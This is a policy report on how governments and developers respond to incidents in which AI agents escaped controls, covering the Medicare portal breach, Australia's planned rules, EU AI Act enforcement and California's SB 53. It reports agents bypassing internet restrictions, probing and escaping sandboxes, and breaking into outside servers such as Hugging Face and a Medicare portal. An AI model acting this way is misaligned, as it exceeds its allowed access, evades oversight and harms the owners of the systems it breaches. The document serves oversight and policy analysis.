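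The new controls have had one public test. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's internet restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Its isolation had failed again, but it responded much faster than in July. Even so, the public knows about the incident only because OpenAI reported it.

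On 12 September, Amodei made a different offer in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which was to bring embedded evaluators into Anthropic. These are outside experts who work inside the company continuously instead of arriving after an accident. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator could have asked on 27 June why the test was still running, and told someone outside the company if the answer was poor.

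Each company has made a pledge, but there is no public evidence yet that evaluators have started work. Once they start, outsiders will be able to judge the arrangement by who pays the evaluators, which internal models they can examine, and whether they can publish without the company's consent. If OpenAI keeps the right to redact that it had in August, the public will learn less than the word "embedded" suggests.

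OpenAI has also proposed that developers complete a safety case before a large training run. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. Training is a sensible time to require one because the agents behind the July attack picked up their habits during training. OpenAI found that they increasingly probed their surroundings during one training run, and that it had sometimes rewarded them by mistake for doing so.

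The proposal's weakness is that a safety case can repeat its writers' mistaken assumptions. A safety case from April 2026 would probably have stated that the test agents had no internet access, because OpenAI believed its sandbox prevented it. An independent tester would have to try to break the sandbox before accepting the argument. OpenAI has asked Congress for mandatory national rules that include independent assessments and incident reporting (Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*). Until such rules exist, each developer decides whether to write a safety case and who can read it.

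## The Medicare portal breach and Australia's planned rules

About three weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, another OpenAI agent broke into a website that provides statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The site belongs to Services Australia, the government agency responsible for Medicare. OpenAI told Services Australia almost twelve weeks after the break-in, in an email to a public inbox. No Australian law clearly required OpenAI to tell anyone, and the government now plans to pass one that would.

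### From the breach to the hearing

OpenAI had asked the agent to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The agent ran on an experimental model for internal training and evaluation, without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* built a timeline from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released to parliament on 23 November. The timeline begins before dawn on 19 June in Canberra, when it was still 18 June in the United States.

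| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the Medicare statistics portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw, informs the Australian Signals Directorate (the cyber intelligence agency) and takes the portal offline | 88 |
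| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the Australian AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes it public | 97 |
| 6 October | OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answers questions at a parliamentary hearing | 109 |

The delay before notification is often given as 84 days, as in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026). That figure counts from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email.

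For the first 54 days, OpenAI apparently did not know what its agent had done. It found out by searching records of billions of training and evaluation runs after the Hugging Face attack. It then took another 29 days to write to Services Australia. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, OpenAI attributed this delay to "validating and investigating the facts". Some checking was reasonable, and OpenAI had many other incidents to sort through, but the portal was online all that time with a flaw that other attackers could have used. A brief warning in August, with details to follow, would have let the agency close it a month earlier.

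AI companies are slow to disclose incidents like this one, and OpenAI was slightly slower than most. The security company Manifold examined 59 publicly reported incidents in which agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend, and found a median of 70 days between the first action and the company's disclosure (IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026)). The true median may be longer, since Manifold could count only disclosed incidents.

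Albanese also objected to how OpenAI delivered the news. Its email described a "security vulnerability" and went to an address for public reports of weaknesses. Staff checked the inbox once a day and missed the message for almost 36 hours. The address would have suited a researcher who had stumbled on the flaw, but not a company whose own agent had exploited it and which had senior contacts in Canberra. Sam Altman had met Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles about a week before the email, though nobody has shown that Altman knew of the breach by then.

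The government was also slow to tell the public. On 18 September an adviser to Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, noticed that OpenAI was about to publish details of other incidents and asked whether this one would be among them. Garrett McDonald, the agency's chief information security officer, replied that he would seek OpenAI's agreement to publish nothing about the breach without mutual consent. Nobody had told the AI Safety Institute about the breach when the minister's office asked the next day whether anyone had, "as we will get asked when they were advised".

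Kwon repeated the company's apology at the October hearing, pointed to its new monitoring and said the company would support compulsory reporting of such incidents (Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026)).

### What the agent reached

According to OpenAI's email, the model found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created and read back a small test file. In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, an OpenAI spokesperson described what the model had seen as aggregate health statistics and internal file names. The portal does not hold patient records, and neither OpenAI nor the government has found evidence that the model reached any.

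Albanese called the direct consequences minor, which seems right about the data. But an intruder who can run commands on a server can often do much more than read statistics. The harm was small mainly because this was a standalone site with little worth taking.

Some details remain in dispute. OpenAI mentioned one small test file, while Services Australia said that the agent wrote "files" to an internal server. Marles said that the agent's dealings with three other sites, including that of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, appeared "entirely normal". But according to Information Age's timeline, the agent tried and failed to obtain non-public medical data from that institute before it turned to Medicare. Both accounts could be true if the agent asked for the data and did not try to get around the refusal. The briefing for Gallagher on 18 September said there was no evidence that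 the agent had accessed "patient-level records, personal information, credentials or data". Read literally, this was more reassuring than OpenAI's email, which admitted that the model had read internal files. Albanese said in November that an investigation was still under way.

### Whether OpenAI had to tell anyone

OpenAI seems to have had no duty to notify. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* reports that disclosure of such incidents was left entirely to the companies, and Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, described the same position at the end of November. Australian privacy law requires organisations to report serious breaches of personal information, but that duty falls on whoever holds the information, which here was Services Australia. As far as anyone knows, the agent saw no personal information anyway. The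 briefing for Gallagher said that the breach had no regulatory implications.

Australian law prohibits breaking into computers, and Marles said the incident "definitely does raise questions" about whether OpenAI had broken the law. Government sources thought it unlikely that the company had, according to an ABC report cited by The Insider. The Australian Federal Police told parliament that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime (HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*). The victim, a government agency, could have made that report itself. No court has considered the question.

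Australia might have had relevant rules by the time of the breach, but the government dropped its plan for ten mandatory AI "guardrails" in 2025 (Region, 2026). Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, said after the breach that "we have no federal oversight of AI models" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*, 2026).

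### The Rapid Review

The government commissioned a review led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, and on 10 November it published and accepted all 18 recommendations. It withheld the full report, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons (Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*). Marles said the report showed that Australia already had very good cyber protections. The public cannot check this without the full report, and the recommendations call for stronger basic defences and fewer government systems reachable from the internet.

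The most important recommendation for developers, Recommendation 3, is that the government consider mandatory, time-bound reporting of misaligned behaviour (model conduct that the developer did not intend) and of cyber incidents caused by agents. The recommendation itself creates no duty to report, and accepting it commits the government to little beyond considering one, but Albanese has promised that reporting will be compulsory.

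A rule of this kind could have covered the Medicare breach even though no personal information leaked. It could also cover warning signs, such as the message boards that OpenAI's staff noticed weeks before the Hugging Face attack. But agents constantly misbehave in small ways, and a developer running billions of tests could overwhelm a regulator with reports of minor incidents, such as an agent opening the wrong folder. The law will need a threshold of seriousness, perhaps whether the agent got past a security barrier or touched a system outside the company.

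It will also have to specify when the reporting period starts. Suppose the limit were 72 hours. If the period started at the breach, OpenAI would have missed the deadline before it knew that anything had happened. If it started with the company's internal record of 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by 15 August. If it started only once the company had validated the facts, OpenAI could argue that its email of 10 September was on time. Starting from the internal record seems best, but this rewards a developer that doesn't look hard for incidents, so it would work only alongside a duty to monitor.

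Recommendation 4 is that the government explore protections for companies that report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities. Another recommendation is that agencies consider criminal penalties for "egregious regulatory non-compliance". It also includes a suggestion for a separate offence for companies that develop a model which "engages in harmful conduct" and fail to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm.

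An offence of failing to prevent harm would avoid the difficulty of proving intent. Prosecutors might be able to show that OpenAI gave an experimental model internet access without adequate monitoring. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said there should never be an argument "that someone didn't know the computer was loaded". Liability would then depend on what counts as reasonable steps to prevent harm. A court could hardly expect a developer to foresee every way an agent might break into a system, but after July 2026 no developer could claim to be surprised that agents do so.

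Most of the other recommendations deal with the government's own preparedness, including AI training for public servants and a study of the research and testing capacity the AI Safety Institute needs. Agencies in charge of national crisis plans are to report by the end of 2026 on how AI could affect the hazards they plan for.

### The planned standards and regulator

On the same day, the government announced that it would legislate for mandatory protections as part of its planned Australian AI Standards. They would apply to "frontier AI" companies that wish to operate in Australia. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six obligations:

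- maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment;
- identify and manage serious risks from their models;
- allow independent evaluation of those models;
- notify the government rapidly of incidents;
- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks;
- respond to updated standards and rules as the technology changes.

"Development" is the most important word in this list for a case like the Medicare breach, because OpenAI had not released the model that broke into the portal.

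A new regulator would enforce the obligations and could impose what the government calls significant penalties. The AI Safety Institute, which opened in early 2026 within the industry department, would assess the models and provide technical expertise. This division makes sense because developers may speak more freely to engineers who cannot fine them. It would also leave the regulator dependent on an institute with limited experience. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the qualified people would come from and how anyone would know they could do the job.

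The announcement came without draft legislation, and most of what a developer would need to know is still undecided.

| Matter | What the government has said | What is undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Those with the most sophisticated models | Whether the threshold depends on computing power, ability, revenue or something else |
| Incident reports | Compulsory and rapid | Which incidents count, and how many hours or days a company has |
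| Evaluation | Independent | How much access testers get, and how they protect trade secrets |
| Penalties | "Significant" | The amounts, and whether directors are personally liable |
| Protection for those who report | It will explore the idea | Whether the law will include it, and for which reports |
| Start date | None | When parliament will pass a bill, and how long companies will have to prepare |

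The timetable seems to have slipped. In September Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister, said the government would introduce a bill by the end of the year and pass it in early 2027. In late November, ASPI's *Australia passes its Digital Duty of Care law* (2026) reported that draft laws were expected in early 2027.

### Enforcing duties on a foreign developer

OpenAI is an American company, and its agent reached the portal over the internet. One objection to the Australian plan is that an Australian regulator cannot inspect computers in California or easily collect a fine there, because courts generally refuse to enforce another country's penalties.

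The objection is weaker for a company with business to lose in Australia. OpenAI sells its products there and is helping to build a very large data centre near Sydney, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). Australia also has a recent model for penalties in the Digital Duty of Care law, which parliament passed in November. The law requires online services, including chatbots, to identify and reduce foreseeable harms, with fines of up to 5% of global turnover. A large developer would find it hard to ignore a comparable fine for failing to report an incident.

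The threat of shutting a company out of the market is less convincing, because Australian businesses and agencies rely on foreign models, and the export controls of June 2026 showed how disruptive a sudden loss of access can be. The plan also seems to leave out developers that do no business in Australia, although their agents could break into an Australian website just as easily. Australia would need help from those developers' own governments.

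Testing is easier to arrange across borders. A parliamentary committee on AI, set up in August, recommended in its final report that evaluators work inside developers with "employee-like access". It suggested that companies training models abroad could meet the requirement through the international network of AI safety institutes (Piper Alderman, *Australia’s AI Inquiry*, 2026). Australia's institute already has an agreement to share research and exchange staff with its British counterpart (UK government, *UK and Australia pact on fast moving AI security risks*). The British institute has no legal power to demand a model, but an Australian law could require developers to obtain that institute's assessment, or an equivalent one, before doing business in Australia. It is unclear whether Britain would want to do another country's compulsory testing.

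The committee also proposed a more direct condition in its early advice of 12 October. Companies that want to train models in Australia would have to give the country's security agencies early access to them. This could work well with developers attracted by Australian land and renewable energy, but a government trying to win their investment may be reluctant to insist on it.

### Whether a report could be used against the company that files it

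A company that reports its own agent's break-in gives the authorities evidence against itself. If the proposed offence becomes law, prosecutors could use that evidence, and lawyers might advise the company to delay reporting and disclose as little as possible. The measures the government is considering therefore conflict, since harsher penalties make honest reporting riskier for the company.

Australia already has "limited use" protections for some cyber incident reports, which restrict how authorities may use the information against the company that supplied it. Recommendation 4 proposes similar protections for AI. In its October letter, the committee wanted to protect information that a developer volunteers. In its final report, it also proposed barring regulators from imposing penalties based on information that companies are required to provide about possible unauthorised activity. Regulators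 could still investigate independently and penalise what they found.

Protecting compulsory reports is generous because a developer would get protection just for obeying the law, and an independent investigation may be difficult when the company holds nearly all the evidence. Services Australia did not know about the breach until OpenAI emailed it, and its staff then checked their own logs against what OpenAI had told them. If the protection covered everything the authorities found by following up a report, a developer could make itself almost immune by filing one. To prevent this, the law would have to let the regulator demand the underlying records and use them.

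It could also limit protection to reports that are prompt and complete. HeadTopics reported that companies making timely reports could expect some protection from penalties. OpenAI would probably have qualified for that protection with a full report in mid-August, but not with the email it sent on 10 September. Charlton said that reports should be timely, complete and sent to the right place, and that OpenAI's had not met those requirements. The government could make the right place clear without waiting for parliament, by giving developers a single contact point staffed around the clock.

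## The EU AI Act: information requests, evaluations and fines

The European Union already has the kind of law Australia is planning. Its AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. By 4 December 2026, the Commission had sent formal questions to more than 30 companies but had announced no model evaluations, orders to restrict a model, or fines.

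### Which models pose systemic risk

Every developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for dangers that come from a model's most advanced abilities and could spread widely enough to harm public health, security or society as a whole.

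The law presumes that a model has such abilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (*Article 51*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu). That is a tenth of the main threshold in the 2023 White House order. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations as six times the number of parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations and fall under the presumption. A model with 30 billion parameters trained on the same data would need about 1.8 × 10²⁴, well below the EU threshold.

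A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that a model will reach it. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its Scientific Panel, a group of outside experts. It considers factors such as the model's size and number of registered users (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* describes the procedure). This partly solves the problem of a small model that is unusually good at hacking, but someone has to notice the model first.

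Developers of open models face lighter documentation duties unless their models pose systemic risk, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The EU therefore covers the open-weight models that the American testing framework reportedly leaves out.

### What Article 55 requires

*Article 55* of the Act gives developers of these models four duties. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. They must assess and reduce systemic risks, including those from developing, selling or using the model. They must record serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. They must protect the model and the computers it runs on against attack. The Commission's *Commission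 starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists chemical and biological weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation among the main dangers.

Article 55 does not specify which customers a developer may accept or which employees may use a model without safeguards. The developer decides, but it must be able to show the AI Office that its decisions reduce the risk enough. The article also sets no deadline in days for incident reports and no standard for adequate security. A voluntary Code of Practice supplies much of this detail.

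### The Code of Practice

Independent experts wrote the Code after consulting companies, researchers and civil society, and the EU published it on 10 July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all developers of general-purpose models, while the third, on safety and security, applies only to those whose models pose systemic risk.

Under that chapter, a developer should keep a register of every device and location that stores unreleased weights, encrypt the weights, and watch for attempts to copy them. Only people and software that need the weights should have access. ASIS International, a professional body for security managers, notes that the Code also calls for multi-factor authentication and limits on sharing accounts and devices. Employees and contractors who could obtain the weights should undergo background checks. A developer may choose other measures if they protect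 the weights equally well.

These rules mostly protect model weights, so they are less detailed about employees who can query a model but cannot copy it. A contractor with a login for testing, like the one reportedly involved in the Mythos Preview leak, would fall under the general rules on accounts.

The Code lets developers choose their safeguards, such as filtering dangerous material out of training data, training the model to refuse, or screening requests and answers. It also mentions opening access in stages, starting with vetted users. Project Glasswing is a restricted release of this kind, and under the Code the developer would have to explain how this release fits into its overall risk assessment.

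After release, the developer should look for new dangers through methods such as user feedback, anonymous reporting channels and rewards for people who find flaws. It should give enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on sale and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Outside evaluators should also test the model before release. The developer can skip outside testing if the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early and found no qualified evaluator. The second exception is reasonable while there are few qualified evaluators, but a developer that offers poor terms may find none willing to work for it.

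The Code sets these deadlines for a first incident report to the AI Office:

| What happened | Days after the developer learns of its model's involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of weights | 5 |
| A person's death | 10 |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 |

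The developer must send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. If a developer learns on 1 March that its agent broke into a shipping company's booking system, it must report by 6 March. If the agent instead permanently disabled a port's control system, the deadline is 3 March. The developer can file before it knows exactly what happened, because the Code also applies when it suspects with reasonable likelihood that its model was the cause. This is stricter than letting a company validate the facts before it reports, which took OpenAI four weeks in the Medicare case.

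Arab 48 reports that the signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral. In 2025 xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign at all.

The Act applies to a company whether or not it signs the Code. A signatory can point to the Code to show that it complies, while a company that hasn't signed must show compliance some other way and can expect more questions. The Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. Missing the Code's five-day deadline would not in itself break the law, but a company that missed it would struggle to argue that it had reported without undue delay.

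### The Commission's powers, from questions to fines

The Commission would normally begin with a request for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that Article 91 lets the Commission demand the documents it needs to check whether a developer complies. Each request must state its purpose and legal basis, set a deadline for the reply, and warn of the fines for false or incomplete answers. OpenAI would risk a fine if it ignored such a request, whereas it was free to ignore Senator Hawley's letter.

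The Commission can evaluate the model itself if the developer's answers are insufficient or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets the rules for these evaluations. The Commission can demand as much access as the developer's employees have, including the weights, the source code and the infrastructure that hosts the model. It can also require the developer to switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing, which would stop the company from studying the tests and training its next model to pass them.

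The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out evaluations. When it judges their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with developers over at least the previous 12 months. Many people who know how to test frontier models have worked for the companies that build them. The regulation does not automatically exclude these people, which is probably sensible, but the Commission will have to decide how much prior paid work should disqualify an expert.

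If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, Article 93 lets the Commission order the developer to reduce that risk. The Commission can also order that a model be restricted, withdrawn or recalled, though etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) says it reserves this for extreme cases. Before issuing an order, it can discuss the problem with the developer and make any resulting promises legally binding.

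In an emergency the Commission can skip some of these stages. The regulation allows it to keep a model off the market as an interim measure if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and a prima facie case that the developer broke the law. A European order could be nearly as sudden as the American export controls of June. However, the Commission would have to identify an infringement of the AI Act, and the developer could challenge the decision at the Court of Justice of the European Union.

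Under Article 101 of the Act, the Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules, mishandles a request for information or refuses access to a model. The fine can be up to 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

For a hypothetical developer with an annual turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is 3% of turnover, or €600 million, since this is more than €15 million. That is about 11 days of turnover. The €15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. It could be severe for a small company, since a developer with a turnover of €50 million could be fined 30% of it.

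These figures are ceilings, and the actual fine depends on the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement. The law uses turnover from the preceding financial year. If the invented developer had a turnover of only €8 billion a year earlier, its ceiling that year would have been €240 million. Such rules are usually read as referring to the year before the Commission's decision, so a developer that delayed a case while its sales grew would raise its maximum fine. The Commission has imposed penalties of this size under other laws. In July it fined Google a total of €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, etailment reports.

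Before it fines a developer, the Commission must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. It has five years from the infringement to impose the fine. A request for information or the opening of proceedings restarts this period, but the total normally cannot exceed ten years.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission was discussing the summer's hacking incidents with OpenAI and Anthropic before it had these powers (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, Reuters, 31 July). It sent its first formal requests in late August. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, but Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported on them three days earlier. The Commission confirmed on 1 September that it had written to more than 30 companies (*EU questions dozens of companies using new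 AI powers*, The Star, 2026).

According to Mondaq, the Commission sent two sets of requests. One dealt with transparency and copyright and went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. The other dealt with safety and security and went to developers of the most advanced models, which the Commission did not name. Press reports often gave the impression that all of these companies had to explain their security practices. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) supports Mondaq's account. It reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission had not written to every developer because it was already in close contact with some.

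The security requests covered how developers guard against model theft and break-outs, how they use outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. Each topic matches a duty in the Act or the Code. Virkkunen later said that the companies had replied and that the AI Office was analysing the answers.

In October the inquiry narrowed to the two companies whose agents had broken into other organisations. On 9 October the Commission's Scientific Panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents. On 14 October Virkkunen announced in Dublin that the AI Office had begun enforcing the rules. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office had found insufficient.

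The Commission asked more questions on 6 November, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had taken place in Europe. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) adds that the Commission also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices, and about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor.

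Virkkunen said the Commission had to ask because, although companies had reported incidents to it, it still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said that developers sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. The five-day deadline doesn't help in such cases, because it starts only when the developer finds out. The Code's monitoring duties are meant to make developers find out sooner, but nobody has yet tested how well they work.

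Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December, although the decision could slip to January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Opening proceedings would be the first formal step towards a fine, but it would not establish that either company had broken the law. It could also cause trouble with Washington, since President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies.

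### Models that never reach the EU market

It is unclear whether the Act covers the incidents that prompted this inquiry. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act regulates only models placed on the EU market and excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before then. An American developer that sells access to European customers is covered wherever its servers are, but most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI never planned to sell.

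Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes one answer from a Commission official. 

The AI Office will not apply the rules while a company is testing a model, but they take effect if the model escapes and affects the EU market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face. This is hard to reconcile with the wording of the Act, under which a company places a model on the market by supplying it to others in the course of business. A company does not supply a model to anyone when its agent breaks into a server.

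Bloomberg's sources suggest that the incidents may also count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Article 55 covers risks that stem from development, but it applies only to general-purpose models, which the Act defines to exclude research models that are not yet on the market. The Act's research exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials, and OpenAI intended its agents to stay in a sandbox.

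The Commission has a better case when a developer uses a model for everyday work. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) addresses internal use by referring to Recital 97, part of the Act's introductory text. Under the recital, the research exclusion applies only to models used solely for research, development and prototyping, and models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. A company that uses a model to write much of its ordinary software is using it for more than research. Recitals are not binding, although courts use them to interpret the law, and no court has ruled on this one.

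Defenders of the Act can also reply that almost every large developer sells some model in Europe. When the AI Office examines that model's risk assessment, it can ask how the company tests and confines its models. This lets the office investigate an unsafe laboratory, but a fine would be easier to defend if the model on sale was itself involved. A small share of the agents in the July attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI does sell.

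AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* quotes Virkkunen as saying that a company that considers its system very dangerous should not put it on the market. If a developer followed this advice but kept using the model internally, the Commission would have less authority over the model.

### Whether documents can show that a control works

So far the Commission has relied on written answers, and a developer can describe a control accurately without knowing that it fails. In June, for example, OpenAI could have sent the AI Office a careful description of a sandbox that its agents were already getting around.

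Uuk reports that several civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers have made a similar criticism in an open letter to EU leaders. They object that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want full enforcement, and they ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about matters such as computing power and test results.

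The Commission replies that it always begins with requests for information and that investigations can follow, as Virkkunen told ECO. It is also building secure test environments to examine the most advanced models itself, according to etailment. Written answers have some value even before then, because a company can be fined for lying in them and the Commission can ask for the underlying records instead of a description. The Commission would have learned more about OpenAI's monitoring from June's alert logs, showing when staff responded, than from any policy document.

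An evaluation would test safeguards much better. Evaluators could send a model a thousand dangerous requests, try known jailbreaks, and count how many got through. They could then repeat this on the version without safeguards to see how much difference the safeguards made.

Controls on staff and agents are harder to evaluate because they belong to the company, not the model. The implementing regulation provides for access to the model and its hosting infrastructure, but does not mention searching offices or interviewing employees. An evaluator with employee-level access might still be able to run a realistic test. With the agreement of a few senior managers, the evaluator could try to copy a harmless file from where the weights are stored and see how long anyone took to respond. The developer's logging would have to stay on during the test, so the Commission could not use its power to disable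 it. It is unclear whether the regulation allows such a test, and the Commission has not said that it plans one.

### The AI Office's staff and expertise

The European Commission's AI Office has few people to carry out these evaluations. Of its 140 staff, 40 work on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*), and *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the evaluation unit had 36 staff in late July. Those 36 have to cover every developer in the world that sells a high-risk frontier model in Europe, and some of these companies release a new model every few months. The UK AI Security Institute has far more technical staff and no fines to administer.

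The Commission can draw on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, including specialists in frontier AI and technical auditing (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). Arab 48 reports that Virkkunen cited the panel when arguing that the EU has sufficient tools to deal with AI systems that get out of control. The Commission can also appoint panel members as evaluators without a separate selection procedure. But most of them have jobs at universities or research organisations, so they are better placed to advise on a test than to spend months running one.

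The Commission's legal position has improved since May, when The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* described it as dependent on companies to volunteer access. OpenAI had just done so with its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, but Anthropic had not yet done so with Mythos. The Commission can now compel access, and a developer that refuses risks a fine. It still has to decide which models to examine first, and it needs somewhere secure to examine them. If it demanded a copy of a frontier model's weights before its test environments were ready, it would become responsible for protecting a file that foreign intelligence services would want to steal. Testing the model on the developer's own servers would probably be safer for a first evaluation.

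## California and New York: published safety frameworks and incident reports

Laws in California and New York require each large developer to write, publish and follow its own safety rules, and to report the most serious incidents to the state. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Neither law lets the state demand a model and test it, as the European Commission can, or block a release because a model is dangerous.

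### From a vetoed bill to "trust but verify"

SB 53 followed a stricter California bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026), SB 1047 included deployment prohibitions, mandatory audits and a dedicated regulatory board. A state working group then produced *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which first set out the "trust but verify" approach, and Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025.

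Under this approach, developers choose their precautions and public bodies check them. Singer and colleagues argue in a Carnegie Endowment report that California's first decisions about the law will shape its oversight for years. The state has to decide which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks must be, and how officials should sort incident reports. Since the report, one contributor has joined the California office that receives incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of the report's advisory group has joined OpenAI.

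### Who has to comply

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 1 trillion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations and exceed SB 53's threshold.

The count includes fine-tuning and other later training. If a developer used 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and another 2 × 10²⁵ to fine-tune it, the total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ would bring the model under the law.

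Any company that trains such a model is a "frontier developer". It must publish a basic report on each new model and report critical safety incidents. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Large developers must also publish a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments and report to the state on internal use.

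The fines also apply only to large developers. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors and almost no sales could train a frontier model, fail to report a serious incident, and face no fine under SB 53. The legislature wanted to exempt smaller companies behind the frontier, but a company that can afford to train a model with 10²⁶ operations is probably not one of them. New York's law has the same gap. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update SB 53's definitions.

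### The framework a company writes for itself

A large developer must explain in its framework how it manages catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

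Several of the ten required topics concern access and monitoring. A developer must describe how it protects unreleased weights from insiders and outsiders, and how it reviews risks before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. It must explain how it handles the risk that a model used internally gets around oversight. But the law sets no minimum for any of these controls. For example, a developer does not have to check customers' identities or keep its logs for a set period.

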